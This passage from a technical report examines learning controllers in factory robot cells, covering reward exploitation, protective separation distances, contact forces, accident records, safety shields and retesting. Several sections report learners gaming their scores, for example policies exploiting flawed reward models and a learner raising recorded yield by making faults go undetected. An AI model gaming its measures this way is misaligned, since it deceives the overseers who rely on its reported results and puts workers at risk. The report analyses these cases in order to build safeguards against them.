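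To fix this, they asked a person to label images while the robot practised. At regular intervals, the system picked the new image that the classifier rated most likely to show success, and the person marked whether it did. Images the classifier was unsure about were less useful to label, because the policy moves towards whatever the classifier rates highly. The real robots took one to four hours to learn tasks such as placing a book on a shelf, and the person labelled 25 to 75 images per run.

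*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) describes the problem on a physical Sawyer arm. Early policies often exploited "delusions", the team's term for cases where the reward model gave high rewards to undesired behaviour. People found these by watching the robot run and drew corrected reward curves for some of the episodes. The team then retrained both the reward model and the policy. Each task typically needed two or three such rounds.

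Errors can also accumulate without anyone seeing odd behaviour. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out that when a robot's own success check wrongly passes an episode, that episode enters the training data as a good example. In its simulations, the robot's joint readings could help separate false successes from real ones, but this relied on velocity differences of about one part in a thousand, too small for a real robot's sensors to detect.

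A learner that changes only three settings can distort its data too. Suppose the plant sends a board for electrical testing only when its force curve looks unusual. If a higher pressing force makes every curve look normal, the plant tests fewer boards and finds fewer faults, and the recorded yield goes up.

All of these documented cases come from laboratories or simulations, so they can't be used to estimate how often production scores go wrong in working factories.

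### Remedies and their limits

Under a weighted penalty, the learner will accept more failures if the extra output is worth more than the added penalties. With a correct $50 penalty, an 8-second cycle with a 0.4% failure rate is worth $360 an hour, more than the original $342, so the learner would choose it despite a failure rate four times the old one. A plant that would not accept this for any gain in output needs a hard constraint instead. But the cell can enforce a constraint only on something it measures in time to act, such as peak force, which is limited to 60 N in the SafeOpt example. The fastest permitted settings often lie close to the limit, where a small sensor error matters most.

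A cap on the change per step limits the damage from any one decision but does little against a persistent error. If each decision may shorten the cycle by at most 0.5%, the learner can still cut it from 10 seconds to 8 in 45 decisions, or about a day and a half. Luo and colleagues likewise found that gentler training only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures. The system therefore also needs a limit on the total change since someone last independently checked the finished product.

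One such check could be an audit of delayed quality. Suppose a laboratory can age boards artificially and identify within a week which ones would fail in the field. It tests 1,000 boards, of which about one should fail at the old rate and about six at the new one. If four or more failures trigger an alarm, the audit catches the change about 85% of the time and raises a false alarm about 2% of the time. It also uses up more than two hours of production. The laboratory should choose the boards at random, without using the learner's records, and the plant should hold the settings still until the result arrives. The audit would still find only faults that artificial ageing brings out.

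Between audits, the plant can track measurements that are not part of the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises engineers to log real task results separately from the reward. These measurements should be able to detect failures that the score misses. When Navasardyan and colleagues combined their three best models by vote, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.76 to 0.78, and it was 0.55 on contact-rich assembly. For the connector cell, an electrical resistance reading would add more than a second assessment of the same images. A separate measurement also loses its value if engineers use it to reject one proposal after another, because the search then gradually selects settings that happen to satisfy it.

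None of these measures separates the learner's effect from everything else that changes in a plant. If a poor batch of connectors arrives in the week the cycle gets shorter, either change could cause a rise in field failures. The plant can distinguish the two causes by running a control cell that does the same job with the original settings, and dividing boards and connectors between the cells at random. The connectors are the likely cause if failures rise in both cells, while the learner's settings are the likely cause if failures rise only in its cell.

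The two cells may differ in other ways, such as the age of their grippers, so the plant should first run both with the original settings and measure the difference. If the faster cycle turns out to be harmless, the plant will also have lost 90 boards an hour by keeping the control cell on the old settings. A plant with only one cell can alternate between old and new settings in random blocks of time, but wear from the fast blocks then carries over into the slow ones. Either way, the plant still doesn't learn of field failures for three months, and by then customers have the boards.

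## How a change in motion changes the risk to people nearby

Neither the connector cell's score nor its 60 N limit accounts for how hard the arm could hit the worker who loads the trays. The two main ways to protect people near a moving robot both depend on the robot's speed.

Speed and separation monitoring keeps enough distance between the robot and people for the robot to stop before it touches them. In the layout in *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), the robot runs at full speed while a person is in the outer zone, slows down when they enter the middle zone and stops when they reach the inner zone. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the robot slow enough that a collision stays within limits for the part of the body it hits.

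### What the standards cover

The main international standard is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in February 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the robot alone, as an incomplete machine, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers complete applications and cells. The 2025 edition incorporates the rules for people working close to robots, which used to be in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066 of 2016. The US standards body ANSI still sells that specification in a package with the new editions (ANSI's *ISO/TS 15066 / ISO 10218-1 / ISO 10218-2*), and the trade magazine Machine Design expects it to become a standard of its own. According to Control Design, another trade magazine, the revision also incorporated guidance on loading and unloading by hand, which is the tray worker's job.

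Learning and artificial intelligence do not appear in Part 1's table of contents, its list of main changes, or ISO's public summary of Part 2. The general requirements still matter for a learning cell. Part 1 has sections on limiting a robot's stopping time and stopping distance, and a mandatory annex on measuring them. Both parts cover hazards from intended use and foreseeable misuse. If a plant lets its learner set speeds up to 1.5 m/s, those speeds are part of the intended use, and the risk assessment should include them from the start.

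### The distance needed to stop in time

In simplified form, the protective distance is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + ½v_r T_s + C.

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the reaction time, from when the person enters the sensor's view to when the arm starts braking, and T_s is the time the arm then takes to stop. The first term is how far the person walks before the arm stops. The second is how far the arm moves before it brakes, and the third is how far it moves while braking. The third term contains a half because an arm that slows evenly averages half its initial speed. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) uses the same approximation. C allows for errors in the measured positions and for how far a hand can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it.

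When a cell does not measure the person's speed, engineers assume a walking pace of 1.6 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.1 s and allowances of 0.2 m, the connector cell needs the following distances.

| | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop after braking begins | 0.30 s | 0.45 s |
| Worker's movement until the arm stops | 0.64 m | 0.88 m |
| Arm's movement before braking | 0.10 m | 0.15 m |
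| Arm's movement while braking | 0.15 m | 0.34 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective distance | 1.09 m | 1.57 m |

Suppose the installer set the protective field, the area in which a person's presence stops the arm, to extend 1.09 m. The learner later raises the arm's speed to 1.5 m/s, and a worker walks straight towards the approaching arm. Even if the sensors are perfect and none of the 0.2 m allowance is needed, the arm hits the worker 0.4 seconds after they enter the field, while still moving at 0.5 m/s. If the whole allowance is needed, the arm hits them sooner, at 0.8 m/s.

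A learner would probably reach 1.5 m/s gradually. If the braking rate stays the same, the protective distance at any speed v is 0.36 + 0.58v + 0.15v² metres. Going from 1.00 to 1.05 m/s adds about 4 cm, which is too little to notice. Ten such steps bring the speed to 1.5 m/s and add 48 cm.

The protective distance can also grow while the speed stays the same, so someone who checks only the speed setting would miss the increase. An arm may take longer to stop when it carries a heavier tool or works at full stretch. If the learner chose a path that extended the arm further, and this raised the stopping time at 1.0 m/s from 0.30 to 0.45 s, the protective distance would rise to about 1.4 m.

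Published separation distances vary widely because they rest on different assumptions. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 m for a small UR3 arm moving at 0.5 m/s. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives only 0.236 m for a larger UR10e at 5 m/s, but that figure leaves out the allowances for reach and for the person's position. It also assumes that the arm stops from that speed within 50 mm, which would require braking at about 25 times the acceleration of gravity.

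A longer field reduces production. Suppose the trays are 1.3 m from the arm. At 1.0 m/s, the worker can load them while the arm runs, but at 1.5 m/s the correct field extends past the trays, so every visit stops the arm. If the arm travels 2 m per cycle, the higher speed saves 0.67 seconds per board, or 8 seconds over 12 boards. One 15-second visit during those 12 boards more than cancels the gain. The learner's score would reflect this loss only if somebody had lengthened the field. With the field still at 1.09 m, the arm would keep running during visits, and the score would show only the time saved.

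### What 2.25 times the energy means for contact

An arm's kinetic energy is ½mv², so raising its speed from 1.0 to 1.5 m/s multiplies that energy by 1.5², or 2.25. In a cell that protects people by keeping them separated from the robot, this adds no energy limit to check, because contact is not allowed at any energy. In a cell that allows contact within set limits, the effect on risk depends on how much of the energy reaches the body.

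*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the usual calculation, which limits the energy transferred to the person and converts that into a top speed for the robot. The body part acts as a spring of stiffness k. The arm and the body part each have an effective mass, the mass that takes part in the collision, written m_r for the robot and m_h for the human. In this model the peak force is

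F = v√(μk), where μ = m_r m_h/(m_r + m_h),

so the highest permitted speed is F_max/√(μk), with F_max the force limit for that part of the body.

Suppose, for example, that an arm with an effective mass of 6 kg hits a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 N/m. The peak force is about 200 N at 1.0 m/s and about 300 N at 1.5 m/s, so the force rises by a factor of 1.5 while the energy rises by a factor of 2.25. Both speeds would meet a force limit of 350 N, but only the slower one would meet a limit of 280 N. The increase in energy alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the faster cell is acceptable.

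That calculation assumes the hand is free to move away. If the hand is resting against the board's fixture, it absorbs all of the arm's energy, and the same model gives a force of about 670 N at the original speed of 1.0 m/s. Trapping the hand does far more harm here than the extra speed. The connector also keeps pressing on a trapped hand for as long as the motors push, so a learner that raises the pressing force from 40 to 55 N increases the danger even if the approach is no faster.

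How much the robot arm's mass affects the force of a collision depends on which part of the body it hits. Doubling the arm's effective mass from 6 kg to 12 kg raises the force on the free hand by only 2%, because the hand is light enough to be pushed aside in either case. The same change raises the force on a torso with an effective mass of 40 kg by 33%.

### Hazards that a speed limit misses

The permitted contact speed also depends on the robot's shape, as *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) points out, because there are limits on pressure as well as force. A push of 20 N from a flat gripper face of 100 mm² gives 0.2 N/mm². The same push through one connector pin with a tip of 0.25 mm² gives 80 N/mm², enough to puncture skin. If the learner saves time by turning the robot's wrist earlier, the pins may point at the worker during the approach,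 even if its speed is unchanged. Part 2 of the standard has a section on the shape and surfaces of tools, but an assessment of the tool in its original orientation does not cover the new one.

A new path can create a place where the arm could trap someone. Guidance published by the CDC, the US public health agency, advises employers to put barriers between a robot and objects such as posts, so that nobody can get into the gap. The installer positions those barriers for the path the arm follows at installation. A shorter path might bring the arm close to a different post, or out from behind a parts feeder that blocks the scanner's view.

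A change of grip can make the robot drop or throw things. Suppose the learner finds that holding a connector nearer its end saves half a second. The connector may then slip while the arm is pressing it and spring out sideways, or it may break. The protective field stops the arm when a person enters, but it cannot stop a connector or fragment that is already in the air. Protecting people from flying parts requires a physical guard or a grip that does not slip.

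Workers also rely on habit. After some weeks beside a robot with a 10-second cycle, a person knows when the arm will be away from the trays and reaches in without looking. If the learner shortens the cycle or changes the order of two moves, the arm may be at the trays when the person reaches in.

### What the accident records show

For *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "cobot" and read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. Of these, 34 involved robots that were fixed in place, and in 32 the robot made contact with the victim while moving under its own power.

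Maintenance was under way in at least 24 of the deaths. In 12 of these, the work was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding a fault. Layne recounts a typical sequence from an earlier investigation, in which a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed the worker. Descriptions mentioned maintenance in 42% of deaths in the first half of the period and 73% in the second, but they also became more detailed, so the work itself may not have changed. Layne thinks his search missed some deaths. He also had no figures for how many people worked near robots, so he could not calculate a rate of risk.

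*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) examines non-fatal accidents using severe-injury reports made to the US safety regulator OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Employers file these reports after an amputation, a hospital admission or the loss of an eye. The study identified 77 robot accidents and coded the written descriptions for tasks, triggers and contributing factors. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which led to 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The paper concludes that plants need guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs. A scanner that detects legs near the floor may miss a hand reaching over a table.

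Unexpected starts were also common in *Identifying human robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes*, which sorted 303 accident reports into seven groups and placed more than 60% of them in "unexpected activation". Patrick Davison, then director of standards development at the US robot industry's association, said in 2015 that serious injuries during production were very unlikely and that accidents usually happened during installation, maintenance and troubleshooting (Association for Advancing Automation). Layne's figures support the emphasis on maintenance but not the claim that serious production injuries are very unlikely, since 17 of his 41 cases do not mention maintenance. Some of those may be production accidents, and others may just be poorly described.

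In *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) identified 1,076 claims, mostly for minor injuries (85% involved at most seven days off work). Contact with objects or equipment caused 58%, overexertion 21% and falls, slips or trips 11%. At least 202 claims involved a robot with its power off. Reviewers classed 76% of claims as involving collaboration with a robot, but they worked from descriptions of one to three sentences and counted jobs such as welding and material handling, so the figure does not measure the share caused by robots designed to work beside people. Annual claims fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards may have helped, though the claims data can't separate their effect from that of other changes in Ohio's factories.

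None of these studies attributes an injury to a learning component, but this is weak evidence of safety because neither Layne nor the Ohio reviewers recorded how the robot's software chose its motion. Layne recorded the type of robot, whether it moved about and whether maintenance was under way. The Ohio reviewers recorded mobility, collaboration, cages and power. Layne believes most of his cases involved traditional industrial robots. Entries in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* have titles such as "Employee Dies From Chest Injuries When Crushed By Robot Arm", and a reader can't tell from such a title whether a learning component had recently changed the arm's speed. To find such a case, an investigator would need the cell's log of settings as well as an account of the injury.

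### Resets, corrections and jams

Many deaths happen when someone enters the cell to fix something, and training on a real robot probably makes people go in more often. People stepped in 30 times during FIND's six-hour run, and the 96-robot fleet needed a reset after every two- to three-minute attempt.

A well-trained robot may jam less often. Suppose people must enter the robot's work area 30 times during training, and training cuts the jams that need a person from four a day to one. After ten days, training has prevented as many entries as it required. If the plant retrains the robot once a month, people go in less often than before, but if it retrains every week, they go in more often. Tuning a few settings needs no resets beyond those of ordinary production, and it can replace visits by an engineer who would otherwise stand beside the arm to adjust it. Some of those visits are still needed,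 for example to refit the accelerometer on a FANUC arm.

The risk depends on how the robot is stopped for each entry as well as on the number of entries. For non-routine work on traditional robots, Layne recommends shutting off all power and locking it out, so that nobody can restart the machine while someone is inside. This suits a weekly repair, but if lockout took two minutes, doing it after every attempt would nearly double the length of a training session, and operators would be tempted to reach in with the power on. A plant that expects frequent resets could instead use a monitored standstill, one of the safety functions in Part 1, in which the safety controller checks that a powered arm stays still while a person is within reach.

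People can also do some of the work from outside the robot's area. The CDC guidance advises employers to install remote diagnostic equipment so that as much troubleshooting as possible can be done from there. A person who corrects a policy with a hand controller could also sit outside the protective field and watch through cameras. For the connector job, the cameras would have to show a 1 mm misalignment clearly, because otherwise the operator will lean in to look.

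## Limits that the learning component cannot change

The usual safety argument for a cell with a learner relies on a simpler component, which the learner cannot alter, to keep the cell within an operating envelope. The learner is free to act inside that envelope. Engineers have to show that everything inside the envelope is acceptably safe and that the simpler component works, but they do not have to prove anything about a network with millions of weights. SafeOpt lacks this separation because it uses the same trials to predict the limits and to improve the score.

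### From the learner to the motor

Suppose the connector learner proposes an approach speed of 1.05 m/s. A check in the cell's software compares this with the envelope's maximum, say 1.1 m/s, and writes the new value into the robot program. The motion controller converts the program into target positions for the joints every few milliseconds, and the motor drives adjust their currents to move the joints to those positions. All of this is ordinary control software, and any part of it may contain an error.

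The safety controller works alongside this chain and receives no information about what the learner proposed. It reads the joint positions, typically through two channels that it compares, and calculates the tool's speed and position itself. It checks them against limits that an engineer stored during commissioning, such as a top speed, a region the arm must not leave, or a standstill while someone is within reach. If the arm exceeds a limit or the readings from the channels do not match, the safety controller brakes the arm and removes power from its motors.

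For this separation to hold, the learner must not be able to change the stored limits or the data behind them. For example, a learner that could edit the declared weight of the tool might invalidate a limit without changing the limit itself.

The arm can also overshoot a speed limit before the safety controller stops it. If a software fault makes the arm accelerate at 4 m/s² past a limit of 1.2 m/s, and the safety controller takes 0.05 seconds to react, the arm reaches 1.4 m/s before it starts to brake. With the stopping figures from the previous section, the protective field then has to extend about 1.47 m, rather than the 1.27 m calculated for 1.2 m/s.

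Fixed limits have to cover the worst case, so they often stop or slow an arm that could have continued safely. More permissive methods recalculate what is safe many times a second.

### Braking before a post

A run-time monitor lets an untrusted controller drive the arm and switches to a trusted backup controller when necessary. Suppose a learned policy moves the connector arm towards a steel post at 1.0 m/s, and the arm needs 15 cm to stop. If the monitor checks every 4 milliseconds, the arm moves 4 mm between checks. The backup, a tested braking routine, has to start while at least 15 cm remain, so the monitor must switch at any check when less than 15.4 cm remain. This calculation holds however bad the policy is. However, braking is the wrong backup if the arm is already pressing someone's hand against a fixture, because a stopped arm keeps the hand trapped.

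A control barrier function slows the arm gradually instead. The designer chooses a quantity h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

This condition limits how fast h can shrink, and at h = 0 it cannot shrink at all. For the post, h is the remaining distance and dh/dt is minus the arm's speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 2 per second, the arm may move at 1.0 m/s when it is 50 cm away, 0.5 m/s at 25 cm and 0.1 m/s at 5 cm. A filter passes on the learner's command if the command meets the condition and otherwise substitutes the nearest one that does.

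An arm that follows this limit slows gradually and needs 2.0 seconds to go from 50 cm to 1 cm from the post, while one that brakes as late as possible needs 0.64 seconds, a substantial difference in a 10-second cycle. Raising α to 10 would let the arm keep its full speed until it is 10 cm away, but it needs 15 cm to stop and would hit the post at nearly 0.6 m/s. The simple condition fails because it assumes that the arm can adopt any commanded speed immediately. A better choice of h subtracts the braking distance from the remaining distance.

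A predictive safety filter calculates where a proposed action would take the arm, then searches for a sequence of further commands that would bring it from there to a safe state. If the search succeeds, the arm carries out the action and the filter stores the sequence. If it fails, the arm follows the sequence stored at the previous step. As long as the arm starts in a safe state and the model is correct, a safe sequence is always available. This filter also allows full speed until about 15 cm from the post, and unlike a fixed braking routine, it may find a way around the post. However, it has to solve a planning problem at every control step.

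### Stopping before a person can arrive

People move, so the filter has to account for everywhere a person could be by the time the arm stops. Reachability analysis calculates that region from the person's last measured position and an assumed top speed. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) assumes that no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s. If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, a hand could by then be up to 60 cm from where the sensors last detected it, plus an allowance for measurement error.

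Their shield also calculates the space the arm would sweep during its next short movement and the braking that would follow. If this overlaps with the space the person could occupy, the arm carries out the most recent stopping movement the shield verified. The shield represents limbs and arm segments as cylinders with rounded ends, so each check takes about half a millisecond. The shield ran 250 times a second, while the learned agent chose a new joint target about five times a second.

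Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation on a six-joint arm mounted on a desk. They used a motion-capture recording of a person walking up to the desk and working with a wrench, and varied the person's position and timing. They trained one agent with the shield and one without, for 6,000 episodes each.

When the targets were random, the unshielded agent hit the person in about 20% of episodes. The shielded agent never did so while moving. Both reached the target in about 65% of episodes by the end. Another 10% of the shielded agent's episodes ended when the person walked into the stopped arm, which counts as safe under this definition. The other 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way.

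The shield also helped the agent learn. In a second experiment, the person stood on the shortest route to the target. The unshielded agent collided in about a quarter of episodes late in training and never learned to reach the target, while the shielded agent learned to go around the person. A collision ended the episode, so the shielded agent had more chances to find the longer route.

The absence of collisions confirms that the software did what its proof requires. It is weaker evidence of how the software would perform in factories, because the proof assumes accurate measurements of the person, which the simulation supplied.

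Stopping for every possible contact wastes time if the contact would be harmless. The SARA shield, described in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024), allows contact if the arm's kinetic energy is low enough. It uses reachability analysis to determine whether the arm could trap a body part or only push it aside, and applies a different energy limit in each case. For a hand hit by a tool with an edge, the limits are 0.375 joules if the hand can move away and 0.02 joules if it is trapped. A connector arm with an effective mass of 6 kg would have to slow to 0.35 m/s in the first case and 0.08 m/s in the second.

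To measure how much protection methods reduce production, researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, in the workspace of a stopped robot. They then simulated how much of its planned motion the robot arm would have completed under each method.

| Protection method | Share of unprotected motion completed (blunt tool) |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
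| Never move faster than 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last possible moment, using reachability | 59.2% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

On a real arm with people beside it, the SARA shield completed 93.7% and the reachability stop 55.9%. The people worked close to the arm throughout, so a cell that a worker visits only briefly would lose much less time under any of these methods. The team also had the arm strike a force-measuring device 100 times, covering four tool shapes and five body parts, and no impact exceeded its limit. The energy limits do not cover a worker who swings a hand into the arm, because they assume that people do not move into it in a way that hurts them.

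### Filters around vision-language-action models

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, added a barrier-function filter to π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, without retraining the model. The filter builds a map of occupied space from depth sensors and converts it into a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle's surface. It then applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and on any object in the gripper, and computes joint speeds that meet the condition at every point while following the model's planned path as closely as possible.

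Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, took a less demanding approach with the same model. A vision-language model identifies one object to avoid, and the filter keeps five ellipsoids covering the gripper, wrist and forearm away from a sixth around that object. The filter follows the object by tracking image points in a camera view. The table's first row comes from 1,600 simulated episodes per method, the second from six simulated conditions with 624 episodes each, and the third from 16 episodes per method on a small real arm.

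| Test | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation | 76.9% | 8.8% | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Agarwal, simulation | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Agarwal, real arm | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The first two rows do not show which filter is better, because the obstacles and the definitions of a collision differ. Agarwal's simulation counts a collision whenever the protected object moves by more than 1 mm. If only recorded contact with the robot counts, the collision rate falls from 53.9% to 13.2%. On the real arm, chance is unlikely to explain the reduction in collisions but could easily explain the difference in task success.

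The time lost to the filters is harder to determine. In the simulation by Wilkinson and colleagues, successful episodes averaged 174 steps with the filter and 161 without it, but the filter also changed which episodes succeeded. Agarwal reports that the barrier corrected about a quarter of all control steps.

Some tasks also became harder, which the average success rate does not show. In one group of tasks, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter reduced success from 49.5% to 39.0%, although successes without a collision rose from 20.8% to 38.2%. Some failures occurred because the filter changes the motion without giving the model a new plan, so the model kept reaching for an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

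These benchmarks used objects as obstacles. Wilkinson and colleagues also demonstrated their filter on a real Franka arm while a person repeatedly reached into the workspace, but they do not report the number of trials or collisions.

*Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a project for Hitachi in which a simulated arm, trained by reinforcement learning, moved a workpiece while a worker entered its space in different ways. Engineers started from a list of general AI risks, identified those that applied to this system, and chose run-time measures against them. Together, these measures form an "AI Safety Envelope" around the learned function.

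In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure increased the share that ended safely, and combining the measures worked better than using any one alone. The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the learned function would have completed safely. Fraunhofer IKS calls the resulting loss of productivity acceptable, but the project description gives no percentages, so plant operators cannot judge this for themselves.

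### How the argument can fail

An envelope protects only against the hazards it represents. When Wilkinson and colleagues left the object in the gripper out of their calculation, collisions rose from 8.8% to 23.3%. Their filter also has to remove the objects to be handled from its obstacle map so that the robot can grasp them. In the connector cell, the board would be one of these objects, and a hand resting on it might disappear from the map too. Agarwal's filter protects one named object and leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded. In six of 624 episodes, the vision-language model misidentified the object, so the filter protected the wrong one. None of these filters protects against a connector that springs out of the gripper.

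The second weakness is the filter's model of the arm. If a heavier tool has raised the stopping time at 1.0 m/s to 0.45 seconds and the filter still uses 0.30, the arm stops 7.5 cm beyond the predicted point and could hit someone even though the filter is working as designed. Engineers therefore need to remeasure stopping distances after a tool change, using the heaviest load and least favourable posture.

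Designers also have to decide what the filter does when it finds no safe command. Agarwal's version executes the model's original command, so it provides no protection in some of the most difficult situations. A verified stop, as in Thumm and Althoff's shield, would be a better default near people.

The argument also weakens if the enforcing component is learned. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a two-armed robot without fencing on a motor production line at Neuromeka, the Korean robot maker where they work. The robot inserted and soldered cables using learned controllers. Another neural network used laser scans to predict which parts of the surrounding space were occupied. The robot stopped if this network predicted something in the work area, and slowed to 70% speed if the network predicted something in a zone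 extending 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table.

The robot completed 108 motors in about 5 hours and 10 minutes, or 172 seconds per motor. Without safety pauses and slowdowns, the cycle took 159 seconds, so interruptions accounted for up to about 8% of production time. Kim and colleagues describe the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system. The run was also too short to establish that the monitor is reliable. A worker had to load or unload parts every 12 to 15 minutes, or about 23 times during the run. Even if the network detected every visit, its true miss rate could still be as high as 12%.

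Even a far better detector could be inadequate. If it missed one visit in 1,000, a line with the same loading schedule would have about one missed visit every 28 eight-hour shifts. A miss might not cause an injury, since the arm could be elsewhere or moving slowly, but the safety argument could no longer depend on the detector alone.

Laboratory results also suggest that perception is a weak point. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compared learned filters that received the true positions of obstacles with filters that had to infer them from images. Both kinds reduced collisions, but collision rates with the image-based filters remained high on two tasks, grabbing and wiping.

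Finally, managers can widen the envelope to increase output. In the SARA comparison, the simplest protection stopped the arm almost all the time when people worked close to it, so managers might want a wider envelope. Kim and colleagues also present smaller zones as a benefit, because frequent stops had interrupted work. A smaller zone is justified if better sensing or faster braking makes it safe.

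Suppose the connector plant instead shortens its protective field from 1.09 m to 0.9 m because visits stop the arm too often. Most visits would still end without contact, because few use up the 0.2 m allowance, so a month without an accident might seem to justify the change. Locking the learner out of the limits does not stop people from changing them, and none of these experiments examined how plants revise their limits. A plant can require a new stopping-distance calculation, signed by someone who is not responsible for output, before anyone changes a stored limit.

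### A learner that stays at the limit

If faster motion always raises the score, a learner that works properly will bring the arm to the highest permitted speed and keep it there. This undermines the assumption, often reasonable for hand-tuned machines, that a machine rarely operates at its limits.

Suppose the connector arm's brakes have worn, so that the protective field is now too short at the top permitted speed but still sufficient at lower speeds. If the engineer's program reaches the top speed in 1% of cycles and the learner reaches it in every cycle, the field is too short in about 86 cycles a day under the program and 8,640 under the learner. A worker who walks in at a random moment is therefore 100 times as likely to enter during such a cycle when the learner is running, even though the envelope and the brakes are the same.

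A learner can also come to rely on the filter. Suppose it proposes 1.5 m/s and the filter reduces this to 1.1 m/s. If the learner records the good score under 1.5 m/s, its model will contain evidence for a speed the arm has never reached. If somebody later raises the limit, the learner may go straight to 1.5 m/s. The cell should therefore record both the proposed and executed values, and the learner should attribute the score to the executed value.

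One way to reduce interventions is to subtract a penalty from the score for each one, but the size of the penalty is difficult to set. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested this in a simple simulated environment. A penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its performance collapsed. A production cell that behaved this way might be safe but produce little, because it would barely move whenever a worker was nearby.

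A simpler precaution is to set the learner's limit below the one the safety controller enforces. If the learner may propose at most 1.1 m/s and the safety controller stops the arm at 1.2 m/s, a stop for excessive speed indicates a fault, and an engineer should find the cause before restarting the cell. If both used the same limit, such stops could become routine.

The plant can track how often a filter intervenes if the filter is meant to do so during normal work. Burn and colleagues suggest intervention frequency as one measure for their proposed architecture, alongside cycle time and how often forces exceed their limits. If interventions become more frequent after the learner changes a setting, the arm may be relying more on the filter. If they become less frequent, the learner could have found a safer motion, or a dirty sensor could be failing to detect the worker, so someone has to test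 the sensor before treating the drop as an improvement.

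## Testing again after the system has changed itself

A test result describes the cell as it was during the test. If the connector cell presses 3,000 good boards at 1.0 m/s, that is evidence about its performance at that speed, with the gripper, program and batch of connectors used that day. An engineer therefore normally approves a fixed configuration by signing a list of hardware, software versions and settings, and anyone can check later whether the cell still matches it. When a learner changes a setting, the cell no longer matches the list, and somebody has to work out which of the old test results still apply.

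*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unchanged reissue of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers AI in safety-related control. Its introduction points out that continuously improving a model undermines verification, because the model's behaviour moves further and further from what engineers tested.

### What a run without failures shows

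If each insertion fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n good insertions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three thousand clean insertions therefore support a failure rate of at most 0.1%. At 450 boards an hour, the rate of the 8-second cycle, the test takes under seven hours. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%.

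A learner that revises a setting every 256 cycles tests each version on only 256 boards. Even if all of them are good, the upper bound on the defect rate is still 1.2%.

The same formula works for hours of operation. To show by testing alone that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, a plant needs about three million hours without one. That is 342 years on one machine, or about four months on 1,000 machines that all run the same version throughout. Engineers have to support such claims mainly with evidence from the design and analysis of the safety controller. That evidence remains valid after the learner changes only if the change affects neither the controller nor the assumptions behind its limits.

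The bound on the risk to people is much weaker. If the worker visits the trays every 15 minutes, the seven-hour test includes only about 27 visits, so up to about 10% of visits could be dangerous even if all 27 go well.

The trials may also be less independent than the formula assumes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, names shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation as causes of correlation between trials. If failures depend mostly on the batch of connectors, 3,000 boards from one batch are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

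Harder tests can find a known fault much sooner. In the textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a fault that appears in 1% of runs takes 458 clean runs to rule out with 99% confidence, but only 13 if a targeted test makes it appear in 30%. The connector plant could check whether a repair worked by deliberately placing boards at the edge of the tolerance, but it could not calculate a production failure rate from the results without knowing how often such boards arrive.

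Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a version will pass by chance. A version with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes the 3,000-board test 5% of the time, so if a learner submits 20 such versions, one will pass on average.

### Telling two policies apart

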